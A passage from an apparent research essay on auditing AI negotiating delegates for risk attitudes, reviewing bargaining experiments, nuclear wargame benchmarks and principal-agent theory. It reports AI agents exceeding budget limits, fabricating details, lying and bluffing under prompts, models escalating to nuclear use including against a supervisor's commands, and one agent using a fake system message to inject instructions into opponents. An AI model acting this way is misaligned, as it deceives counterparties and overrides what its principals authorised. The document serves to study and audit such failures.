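A competition at MIT provides much more evidence on aggressive bargaining. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes how 278 people wrote prompts for AI agents, which then carried out 180,098 negotiations over such things as the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. A language model scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests) and for warmth (friendliness and sympathy).

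Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal. The gain was small in negotiations over several issues, where a rise from 0 to 100 in dominance was associated with about 41 more points on a base of roughly 1,800. Warm agents got slightly worse terms, with about 61 fewer points for the same rise in warmth, but they reached more deals and did better overall. About a third of all negotiations ended without a deal. In negotiations over price alone, the fitted model predicts a deal 55 per cent of the time for an agent with a warmth of 0 and 73 per cent for one with a warmth of 100.

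Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that dominance raises the risk of impasse, noting that dominant agents had longer conversations and that longer conversations failed more often. But in their appendix regressions, dominance has almost no effect on the chance of a deal once warmth is taken into account. Coldness seems to have been a greater risk to deals than dominance, which did little harm when the agent was warm.

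Two of the entries fit this reading. "The Art of the Deal" scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to gain anything for itself. "Therapist 2.0" scored 85 for dominance and 95 for warmth, and was good at both reaching deals and getting value from them. An auditor who replays a negotiation should therefore vary the tone of an ultimatum as well as its terms, because the same demand may be much safer in friendlier words.

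These are correlations between prompts that differed in many other ways, and every negotiation was a one-off. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* also reports a caveat from Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other side behaves. A small supplier with one large customer might put up with an ultimatum that would drive a bigger firm away.

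The prompt for "The Art of the Deal" told the agent to lie about deadlines and issue ultimatums, bluffing if necessary. An audit would trace nearly every threat the agent made to this prompt. The prompt's designer had authorised the escalation, but may not have expected it to lose so many deals.

One agent in the competition, "Inject+Voss", sent its opponents what looked like a system message, asking them to list their offers from the opening one to the "best and final". Many language models follow such messages, and an auditor could easily overlook them. If a delegate suddenly reveals its limit or changes its position, the auditor should check whether the instruction to do so came from the principal or from the other side.

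### Broken limits are not always gambles

A delegate can break an explicit limit without taking any risk. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine language models bought and sold products such as cars, electronics and houses. Each buyer had orders to reject any deal above its budget. Buyers went over budget in anywhere from 0.36 per cent of cases, for GPT-4o-mini, to 11.76 per cent, for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Sellers, who had orders not to sell below cost, did so in 0.31 to 7.91 per cent of cases.

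A purchase at a known price above the budget involves no gamble, so no value of r can explain it. The buyer must have lost track of its instructions, made an arithmetic mistake or given in to pressure. These models are old by current standards (the newest was OpenAI's o3), so the rates are a poor guide to what a delegate would do today. The distinction still applies, because breaking a spending limit and issuing an unauthorised ultimatum are both breaches, but only the ultimatum involves risk.

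A buyer's error can also look like stubbornness. Some buyers kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price, until the talks reached the 30-round limit. Zhu and colleagues call this a deadlock, and found it mainly among weaker models with low budgets. In their lowest-budget condition, the buyer's budget was 20 per cent below the seller's cost, so there was no bargaining range and the right move was to refuse and stop. Someone who saw only the failed negotiation might take the buyer for a hard bargainer, when it had not recognised that no deal was possible.

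Buyers with larger budgets bargained less and accepted the first price within their budget, even when the size of the budget should not have mattered. Discounts at the highest and lowest budgets differed by nearly 9 percentage points. These buyers treated a limit as a target, whereas Pan and colleagues' delegates sometimes treated a target as a limit. In either case, the auditor should check how the principal labelled the number and whether the delegate kept that label.

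An audit is harder still when the principal gave few instructions and had no further contact with the delegate. In Project Deal, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each, then set up an agent with a $100 budget for each of them. The agents closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without asking anyone for approval. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic notes that it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

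The interview is the only possible source of authority for anything these agents did. One participant asked for an agent that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. This allows a low opening offer, but it doesn't settle whether the agent could walk away from a good price. Another wanted coworkers to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", so almost any ultimatum from his agent would have been a breach. One agent made up details about having just moved house. That did no harm in a chat about borrowing a dog, but an agent that invents a new home could also invent a rival buyer, which would be a false threat.

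Aggressive instructions didn't significantly change whether an item sold, and they didn't affect its price once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of people who gave such instructions. An auditor therefore can't assume that a delegate with an aggressive prompt behaved aggressively, and has to read the messages it sent.

The principals' satisfaction is also weak evidence that no unauthorised commitments were made. Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel, and in two runs it secretly gave some people a less capable model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus was the seller, and the median price in the market was $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 was fair to both sides. If people don't notice a worse price, they are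 unlikely to notice an ultimatum in a conversation they never saw, especially if the ultimatum worked.

### When language models give way

Language models can be the more cautious bargainers, as they were in one careful comparison. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a three-player trading game for *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. Each player holds coloured chips and has private values for most of the colours. The players take turns proposing a swap, which the other two accept or reject, and the game ends after nine proposals.

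In the experiment, 216 people played for real money, and then language models and purpose-built Bayesian agents played from the same starting positions. A Bayesian agent lists the values the other players might have, removes those that don't fit the players' responses, and proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself. The Bayesian agents did best, reaching 74 to 80 per cent of the largest possible joint gain, even though other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. In the version with three colours, GPT-4o reached 62 per cent and people 59. GPT-4o offered generous terms and accepted most offers, while people made proposals that looked fairer but were rejected more often.

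The Bayesian agents maximize their average gain, so their r is exactly 1 by design. Like the risk-neutral delegate that made the low final offer in the earlier example, they can do best on average with proposals that often fail, so having many offers rejected doesn't show a taste for risk. A rejection also did little harm in this game, because it used up a turn and left everyone's chips where they were. Making such proposals would be reckless if each rejection could start a lawsuit. An auditor who counts rejected offers without checking what each rejection put at stake will overrate the danger of some delegates and underrate that of others.

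GPT-4o's generosity is just as hard to interpret. It may reflect risk aversion, or GPT-4o may have offered more to be safe because it couldn't predict well what the other players would accept. Qian and colleagues also never mixed the groups, so the results don't show how a language model would respond to a Bayesian agent's demands. Both language models they compared date from 2024.

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models with human negotiators, including in six scenarios that gave one side more power than the other. People adapted to the situation, but the models took positions at the extremes of the possible agreements regardless of their leverage. A negotiator who was weighing the risks would normally ask for less when the other side could easily go elsewhere. If a delegate makes the same demand in both situations, its firmness may be a habit,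 and an r calculated from that demand would be misleading.

### Telling a risk gap from a mistake

The record of a negotiation can prove that a delegate made a threat no instruction allowed. It rarely shows what the delegate believed about the odds or about its principal's limit, and without knowing those beliefs an auditor can't tell boldness from error. The earlier test, in which the delegate writes down its estimate of the odds before each move, helps here too if the delegate also writes down the lowest price it thinks its principal would take. In the bicycle example, where the seller would take $700 and the ultimatum carries a 15 per cent chance of breakdown, the two answers would show whether the delegate misjudged the odds, misjudged the seller's limit, or judged both correctly and took the risk anyway.

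| Lowest price the delegate thinks the seller would take | Its estimate of the chance that the buyer leaves | Likely cause of the ultimatum |
|---|---|---|
| $720 | Any | Misread instruction |
| $700 | 3% | Optimism about the buyer |
| $700 | 15% | Greater willingness to take the risk |

If the chance of breakdown had really been 3 per cent, and the buyer had still been as likely to pay $720, the seller would have approved the ultimatum too. The delegate in the third row, by contrast, understood both the instruction and the danger but went ahead anyway.

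Even then, the cause may be that the delegate's objective gives too little weight to the principal's losses, as a biased leader does, rather than a risk gap. To test for this, the auditor can replay the decision with a larger loss from breakdown, such as a $30 storage fee if the bicycle goes unsold. A delegate that takes the seller's losses into account should become more careful, at least when the decision is close. If the fee makes no difference at any odds, the delegate is probably ignoring the loss.

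The auditor can also learn little about the size of a gap from one ultimatum. If the delegate believed the odds in the example and weighed the payoffs properly, its r must be above about 0.7, but it could be 0.8 or 3. The auditor needs many such decisions at different odds to narrow the range. Some replays should leave out the written questions, because these may change how the delegate behaves, just as a user who said only "I'll leave it to you" changed how Pan and colleagues' delegates behaved.

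## Testing the AI in simulated international crises

Researchers use simulated international crises because they cannot hand a real one to an AI to see how far it would escalate. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, point out that language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach those humans. Simulated crises can also show how a negotiator behaves when a breakdown in talks would be catastrophic, which low-stakes tests, such as negotiating the sale of a bicycle, cannot.

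To detect a risk gap, testers need to measure the principal's attitude to risk so that they can compare the AI's with it. People should face the same decisions as the AI, because a crisis that leads most people to choose war may lead a faithful AI to choose it too. The AI needs ways to concede that sometimes leave its principal better off than fighting on. Testers should vary the deadline while keeping the rest of the crisis the same, and should run each situation many times, because language models often answer the same question differently. The main studies so far each do some of this, but none measured a principal's attitude to risk.

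### Three models in 21 nuclear crises

In the most elaborate of these studies, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a tournament between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash using two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a signal and an action. The signal was a public statement of what it intended to do, but the action could differ, so a model could bluff or go further than it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options, which they saw as descriptions without numbers. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. The other 21 ranged from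 diplomatic protests through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

In 95 per cent of games, both sides at least announced that they were considering nuclear weapons. The table shows how often each model reached the higher levels.

| Level reached or passed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
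| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The figures for tactical use may be slightly too high because the ladder places threats against cities above tactical strikes. A model that made such a threat counts as having passed the tactical level even if it never fired a weapon. Each model also played only 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so the difference between Claude and GPT-5.2 (12 games against 9) is too small to rank them.

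No model chose any of the eight concessions, though models that were losing sometimes reduced their violence. The mildest action any of them took was returning to starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. The models' threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 per cent of the 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that".

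GPT-5.2 escalated past the tactical level more often when it had a deadline. In nine games the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 passed the tactical level in one of six games and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it passed that level in all eight games and won six of them. If the games were independent, a difference in escalation this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000, so it is probably real.

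GPT-5.2 also reached full nuclear war twice, both times because of the simulation's accident rule, which gave any nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into an action one to three rungs higher. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Gemini was the only model to choose full nuclear war, which it did once, on the fourth turn of a crisis about a feared first strike.

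A principal would still count the accidents as part of the risk. A final warning is one rung below full nuclear war, so any accident at that level starts a full nuclear war. If the chance of an accident is 10 per cent a turn, five turns of final warnings would carry a 41 per cent chance of such a war.

### A game that rewarded escalation

These results do not show that AI negotiators' risk attitudes differ from those of the people they represent, because the models played the leaders themselves instead of representing them. No people played the same games, so nobody knows whether students or generals would have done better under the same rules.

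The closest thing to a principal was the leader profile that came with each role. President Alpha was cautious and deliberative, with a moderate tolerance for risk, while Premier Beta was unpredictable and dramatic, with a high tolerance. A model that gambled as Beta was therefore following its instructions. Payne argues that the profiles did not drive the results, since each model kept its own style whichever leader it played. If a model took the same risks in both roles, it was not following the risk attitudes in the profiles, which would be some evidence of a gap between its attitude and its principal's. But a model could keep its style while taking different risks, so an evaluator would need to compare each model's escalation in the two roles.

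The scoring made escalation attractive to any player. After each turn, territory moved towards the side that had chosen the higher rung, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A concession therefore lost at least as much territory as returning to the starting positions, and gained nothing unless it calmed the opponent. A side could even win by choosing full nuclear war, as long as its opponent didn't choose it too. Another rule gave threats against cities much less weight until one side had passed the tactical level, so the first nuclear strike made later threats more valuable.

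Payne calls the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but a competent player would do roughly the same under these rules. The scenario texts also discouraged concessions. In the first-strike crisis, for example, the models read that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction".

The scoring may also explain much of what GPT-5.2 did under a deadline. Suppose that a principal values winning at 100, losing the dispute at 20 and nuclear war at 0. It is the last turn, the principal's side is behind, and escalating will either win the dispute, with probability w, or cause a nuclear war. For a principal with an r of 0.5, escalating is worth

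w × √100 = 10w,

and accepting defeat is worth √20, or 4.47. This principal would escalate only if w were above about 45 per cent. A risk-neutral principal would do so if w were above 20 per cent.

If the score treats defeat and nuclear war as equally bad, with both worth 0, any player with a positive r should escalate however small the chance of success, because escalating can't score lower than defeat. The tournament's scoring was close to this. In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 described nuclear use as "extremely dangerous" but added that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Even a very cautious player would reason this way if no result scored lower than defeat. GPT-5.2's position also resembles that of the assistant with one round left in Jarne Ornia and colleagues' model.

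The scenarios may also have contributed to the change, because the games with deadlines used different crises from the open-ended ones. The open-ended games concerned alliances and rising powers, while those with deadlines included a plot to overthrow the government and an expected nuclear first strike. Payne accepts that the tournament cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. However, he mentions that GPT-5.2 de-escalated in earlier rounds of the first-strike crisis that had no enforced deadline, which suggests that the deadline itself had some effect.

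The models may also have escalated because they misjudged their opponents, which their predictions help to test. Gemini expected more aggression than it met, which may explain some of its own, while GPT-5.2 expected too little. Claude overestimated its opponents' aggression about as often as it underestimated it, yet it passed the tactical level in more games than either of the other models, so misjudgment is unlikely to explain its escalation.

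How far a crisis escalated also depended on which models were playing. In the alliance crisis, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same crisis, the game reached a nuclear attack on a military base, and when Claude played Gemini, it reached threats against cities. Each pairing played only one game, but the results suggest that escalation is not a fixed property of one model.

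### Comparisons with people

Two studies from 2024 began much of this research. In one, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions remained more common and nuclear strikes were rare. It also describes a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues found catastrophic behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. These strikes do not establish that the models' attitudes to risk differed from the supervisor's, because a model can disobey an order for other reasons.

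The second study, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China without nuclear options. Later papers differ in how strongly they describe the result. Payne writes that the models were "significantly more aggressive", while Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, quotes the milder finding that their responses "can be more aggressive" and change a good deal with the scenario. The milder version doesn't support a general rule that AI is more aggressive than experts.

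*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students in four simulations from American MBA programmes, on the Arctic, the Middle East, Taiwan and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played one actor, such as Japan or Qatar, and chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The models received the same briefings and menus.

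In the first round, the models' rate of agreement with the students ranged from 25 per cent (Grok 4.1) to 54 per cent (Gemini 3). In the second round, it fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Random guessing from menus of this size would match the students' choices 17 to 33 per cent of the time, so the models' second-round predictions were little better than chance.

The drop may come from the experiment's design. The students discussed the results of the first round before they chose again, but the published prompt has the model decide for every actor in both rounds within a single answer, which would leave it without those results. Agreement also doesn't show whether the students or the models were bolder. Using the instructors' ratings of how severe each action was, Solopova and colleagues found that students and models all moved to harsher actions in the second round, with the students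 somewhere in the middle. The models most often explained their choices in terms of stability and de-escalation, so an evaluator who read only the explanations would have missed the escalation.

Researchers can also use historical decisions as a baseline. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, a 2026 study of a simulated dispute over Greenland, compares AI models' choices with those of human decision-makers in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. Unlike students in a simulation, those leaders faced real losses. But their options varied from crisis to crisis, so it is hard to say what any of them would have done in the simulation.

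The comparison between models and people tends to reverse outside international crises. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 studies, finds that models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to game theory's predictions than people in bargaining, cooperation and coordination games. A model that launches missiles in a wargame may therefore still negotiate generously over money.

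### Eight models and 151 nuclear scenarios

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI tested a much larger set of decisions. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios for their benchmark. Of these, 76 are about how far a state should escalate a conflict. The other 75 are split equally among arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. The team turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the countries and adding sentences. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 responses.

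The model acts as an adviser and recommends one option. In the escalation scenarios, the options are not to escalate, to threaten conventional force, to use conventional force, to threaten nuclear force, or to use nuclear force. A model that picked at random would choose a nuclear option 40 per cent of the time. The tested models did so in 8 to 23 per cent of responses, and nearly all of those responses recommended threatening nuclear force rather than using it.

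| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Prompts with the same answer in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 20% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 8% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 22% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9% | 0.7% | 36% |
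| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 15% | 0.9% | 37% |

The last column shows why one run is not enough. Across all the models, the five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42 per cent of prompts, which accounted for 78 per cent of its nuclear answers, so it did not consistently favour nuclear threats. Consistency doesn't make a model safe, however, since Gemini was the most consistent of the eight and also recommended nuclear use most often.

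To test the effect of wording, Jensen and colleagues added two sentences to some prompts. One described the situation as a threat to the state's survival, and the other raised a nuclear strike as a possible response. When the second sentence referred to a strategic strike, the share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The share did not change significantly for any of the other five models. When the second sentence referred to a tactical strike, the share changed significantly only for DeepSeek, by 5.4 points.

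This kind of change may be reasonable, because a threat to survival is new information and many principals would accept more risk if they believed the threat was real. The mention of a strike is more worrying, because it adds only that someone favours a strike or that one is possible. But the two sentences always appeared together, so the benchmark cannot show which one caused the change.

Changing the country the model advised had a larger effect than changing the wording. On average, the eight models gave nuclear answers 31 per cent of the time for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. GLM's share was 55 per cent for North Korea and 13 per cent for the United States. Claude's share varied much less, from 7 per cent for Israel to 16 per cent for Pakistan.

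This is the closest any of these studies comes to changing the principal. The models may have been adapting sensibly to each state's policy, or they may equally have been repeating a stereotype. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a follow-up test a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know what each government would want in the same scenario, but the benchmark has no human answers.

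A model's answers on escalation were also a poor guide to its answers on other questions. Claude was among the models least likely to recommend nuclear threats, but it advised against joining arms-control agreements 54 per cent of the time, more often than five of the other seven models. The rates ranged from 41 per cent for ERNIE to 72 per cent for GLM. When asked about stopping another state's programme, the models favoured the most forceful intervention in between under 1 per cent of answers (Claude) and 9 per cent (DeepSeek). Every model advised against building nuclear weapons at least 99 per cent of the time.

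The fixed menu leaves out much of what negotiators do. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation responses and in 14 of the 24 on arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Negotiators often use conditional offers to avoid both surrender and breakdown, so a test that doesn't allow them may make a model look less willing to compromise than it is.

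### Why the same model looks both cautious and reckless

GPT-5.2 took part in several of these studies, and it behaved very differently in three of them.

| Study | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leader in a crisis with no deadline | Passed the tactical nuclear level in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne | Leader in a crisis with a deadline | Passed it in 8 of 8 games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a real country | Recommended nuclear use in under 0.01% of responses |
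| Touchent | Adviser in a board game with no possible retaliation | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

In Touchent's game, two invented countries compete for a resource and only the model's side has nuclear weapons. The prompt states that the leadership expects to win, that a launch wins immediately and that the other side cannot retaliate. It doesn't mention civilians or ethics. A launch is therefore not a gamble, so launching shows nothing about a model's attitude to risk. A model that refuses must be giving weight to something the game doesn't score.

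Some models did refuse, but how often they did so depended on small details of the prompt. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told Claude which language to reason in. Telling it to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, even though the prompt was already in English. When told to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37 per cent of runs.

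Much of the disagreement between the studies therefore comes from differences in what they reward. Touchent's game made nuclear use safe and decisive, and Payne's tournament made it a good way to avoid losing. The models Jensen and colleagues tested had no score to maximize and gave advice about countries whose real policies they had information about. The labels on options also matter, since models in Payne's 2025 framing study almost never chose an option labelled "escalate".

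In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) varied seven factors independently in five imagined military interventions to find out which ones matter. Each factor had two possible values, such as a chance of victory of at least 70 per cent or at most 30, and he tried all 128 combinations in each scenario. GPT-4o-mini rated every version 100 times, from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

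High domestic support raised the rating by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. Heavy casualties, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by roughly 5 to 10 points. A closing window of opportunity made little difference in most scenarios, which seems to conflict with the effect of deadlines on GPT-5.2. But a window that is "closing soon" puts much less pressure on a model than a final turn on which one side is certain to lose, and Chupilkin tested older models. His method is now more useful than his numbers, because it varies the chance of victory, the expected harm and the time available while keeping the rest of the scenario the same.

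### A test that includes the principal

A direct test of divergence would start with people acting as principals with money at stake. Each would read about a crisis in which winning pays 100, losing the dispute pays 20 and war pays nothing. The tester would ask stepwise questions, as in the earlier test with a sure 50, to find the lowest chance of success at which each principal would escalate. The principal would then write instructions for the AI in their own words.

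The AI would negotiate from those instructions against a scripted opponent that concedes at a rate the tester knows. It could make threats or conditional offers, or settle for a compromise worth 50. The game should include some points where the principal's best choice is to concede and others where it is to escalate, so that an AI that never concedes would do visibly worse for its principal. Before each important move, the tester would pause the game, show the principal what the AI knows, and ask what it should do. The principal would answer without seeing the AI's choice or its result.

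The main results would be how often the AI escalated when its principal would not have, and how often it held back when the principal would have escalated. The overall escalation rate could hide both errors, since an AI that is too bold in some situations and too timid in others might escalate about as often as its principal.

The tester should run every crisis with and without a deadline, keeping the payoffs and the odds of success at the moment of decision the same. If the principal and the AI both become bolder when time is short, the deadline has not created a gap between them. The tester should also describe each move in two ways and, as before, state the odds in some runs and have the AI estimate them in others. Suppose the AI escalates at a 30 per cent chance of success when its principal would rather lose the dispute. If it does so with and without the deadline, under both descriptions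 and when told the true odds, then haste, wording and optimism are all unlikely causes. The tester could then make war more damaging to the principal to check that the AI considers those losses at all.

Five runs of each decision would not be enough. An AI that escalates 20 per cent of the time has a 33 per cent chance of never escalating in five runs, but only about a 1 per cent chance in 20 runs. After playing the scripted opponent, the AI should also play against other AIs, since the games in the alliance crisis went so differently depending on which AIs were paired.

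Finally, some principals in the simulations should give their instructions to another person instead of an AI. In Chakravarty and colleagues' experiments, people took more risk with a stranger's money than with their own, so a human delegate may also escalate against the principal's wishes. If people and AIs depart from the same instructions equally often, replacing the AI with a person would not solve the problem, and principals may need to write better instructions or make the final decision themselves.

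## Deciding whether alignment, bargaining or both failed

After a conflict between AI negotiators, the principals need to know what to repair. An alignment failure calls for a different delegate, and a bargaining failure calls for a better way to share information or enforce promises. After a joint failure, either repair would be enough.

### The case for each verdict

Fearon showed that two cautious principals who agree on the odds always have some division that both prefer to a fight. If they send two delegates with an r of 2 and the delegates fight, the argument for blaming alignment is that only the negotiators have changed, while the sum at stake, the odds and the cost of fighting have stayed the same.

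*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) supplies economists' terms for how this happens. The paper is about an AI supervisor that assigns subtasks to other AI agents, but it describes two problems between a principal and its own delegate that also arise when the principal is a person. In adverse selection, the principal can't see an agent's traits, such as a taste for gambling, when choosing it. In moral hazard, the principal can't see what the agent does afterwards, such as sending an ultimatum.

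A bold delegate causes a fight only against some opponents, so such cases are hard to classify. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists deceptive bargaining among strategic failures, which arise because agents serve principals with different interests. Yet it attributes deceptive bargaining to the gap between one principal's instructions and its own agent's conduct.

One reason to blame bargaining is that faithful delegates sometimes fight too. *The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009) describes a country that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a rival that can't tell which. A strong country has a 75% chance of winning a war, and a weak one has a 25% chance. Suppose that the winner takes resources worth 100, that war costs each side 10, and that both sides are risk-neutral. A strong country then won't accept less than 65. Because a weak country can pretend to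 be strong, the rival must offer 65 to be sure of peace. That would leave it with 35, less than the 40 it can expect from fighting. The risk of war in this example doesn't depend on anyone misrepresenting a principal's wishes or being unusually willing to take risks.

Faithful delegates can also fight because nobody can enforce a promise. Suppose that two principals with an r of 0.5 will divide 100 next year, and that a fight would again destroy 20. Each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning a fight today, but A's chance will rise to 75 per cent by next year. A fight is worth 20 to B today but would be worth only 5 next year, when A could settle by offering B slightly more than 5. B's faithful delegate therefore fights now, although both principals would prefer a binding agreement to split the money evenly.

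*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) generalizes the point, arguing that an AI can follow its specification perfectly and still take part in collective behaviour that does harm. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* goes further, arguing that because people's aims conflict, AIs that serve them faithfully will inherit those conflicts and act on them too fast for human institutions to settle. But conflicting aims don't by themselves prevent agreement, as buyers and sellers show every day. A faithful AI delegate whose principal dreads a fight will look for a deal, and can stop to ask before doing anything drastic. The argument therefore holds only if there is a further obstacle, such as private information, unenforceable promises or a pace that leaves no time to ask.

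Experiments with teams of AI agents give this view some indirect support. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in business consulting and software. The teams met business goals better but followed ethical specifications less well. Agents working on a narrow part of a problem dropped the wider ethical constraints, and aligned agents failed to correct misaligned ones. But each team worked for one client, so the experiments did not involve negotiation between rivals.

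*Worse Together* (2026) comes closer because it gives each of several users a separate agent. In four test environments, these agents often served the users worse than a single coordinator did. Many of the causes were mundane, such as agents that stopped participating, left work unfinished or never received a user's request. Using a single coordinator also removes both the separate interests and the separate information, so the comparison can't show which of them made the results worse.

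Alignment and bargaining both failed if a risk gap did harm only because the parties were also uncertain about each other. This verdict is informative when it means that correcting the risk gap alone would have prevented the conflict, and that supplying the missing information alone would have prevented it too. A vaguer claim that the conflict had more than one necessary condition would always be true, and so uninformative. The two delegates, for example, would also not have fought if there had been no money to divide.

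### Agency as a separate cause of war

Scholars of war have had a similar disagreement about leaders. Fearon gives three reasons why rational states fail to reach a bargain: private information, promises that nobody can enforce, and stakes that the parties can't divide. Jackson and Morelli add agency problems, where a leader's incentives differ from the population's, and disputes among many parties in which some coalition can block every agreement. *Data and Five Reasons for War* lists the economist Christopher Blattman's five reasons, which also include leaders' unchecked interests alongside uncertainty and commitment problems.

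Jackson and Morelli describe all five causes of war they list as reasons for bargaining failure. They would call a war caused by a biased leader a bargaining failure with an underlying agency problem, whereas here it counts as an alignment failure. Part of the dispute over AI negotiators is therefore about words. Distinguishing between causes is still useful because the cause can affect how long a war lasts. Jackson and Morelli expect a war over private information to end fairly soon, since fighting reveals who is strong, provided the sides can then make a credible agreement. A war over unenforceable promises may last until one side wins or the costs become overwhelming.

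Not everyone accepts that agency is a cause in its own right. Davis, in *War as a Redistributive Problem*, quotes the political scientist David Lake, who thinks one can treat a country's position as the sum of its citizens' preferences. Davis takes a position in between, with a model in which a government's favouritism leads to war only if transferring money between groups wastes some of it. Suppose a government cares much more about arms makers, who gain from war, than about conscripts, who suffer from it. If it could move money between the two groups at no cost, it would still make peace, because peace leaves more to share out and the government could then compensate the arms makers.

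The analogy with AI is loose, since Davis writes about groups of citizens, not attitudes to risk. A principal can't compensate a program for giving up a fight, but it can usually overrule the program easily. So when a misaligned delegate starts a conflict, a useful question is what stopped the principal from intervening. Perhaps the principal could not see the messages, or had already made the delegate's threat binding.

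### Measuring control and cooperation separately

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) defines the two kinds of failure mathematically. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Each outcome has one set of payoffs for the agents and another for the principals. A control problem occurs when an agent doesn't act in line with its principal's preferences. A cooperation problem occurs when the agents don't work well together, even if each is serving its principal. The paper divides each problem into alignment, which concerns what the players want, and capability, which concerns how well they get it.

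| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | How much of the payoff within its reach an agent obtains, given what the others do |
| Cooperation | How closely the agents' preferences match one another | How far the agents improve on the worst equilibrium, towards the best total they could reach |

All four measures run from 0 to 1. To find the first, Sourbut and colleagues rescale the payoffs of the agent and the principal so that identical preferences give identical numbers. They then calculate

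individual alignment = 1 − ½ × (distance between the two sets of rescaled payoffs).

An alignment score of 1 means the agent and principal have identical preferences, and 0 means they have opposite ones. The score also compares preferences between gambles, so a difference in risk attitudes lowers it even if the agent and principal rank all certain outcomes in the same order. An agent that has the right preferences but miscalculates scores lower on capability instead.

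The last measure uses equilibria, which are outcomes in which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. If the agents would average 3 in the worst equilibrium and could average 4 at best, competent agents that average 3.5 have a collective capability of 0.5.

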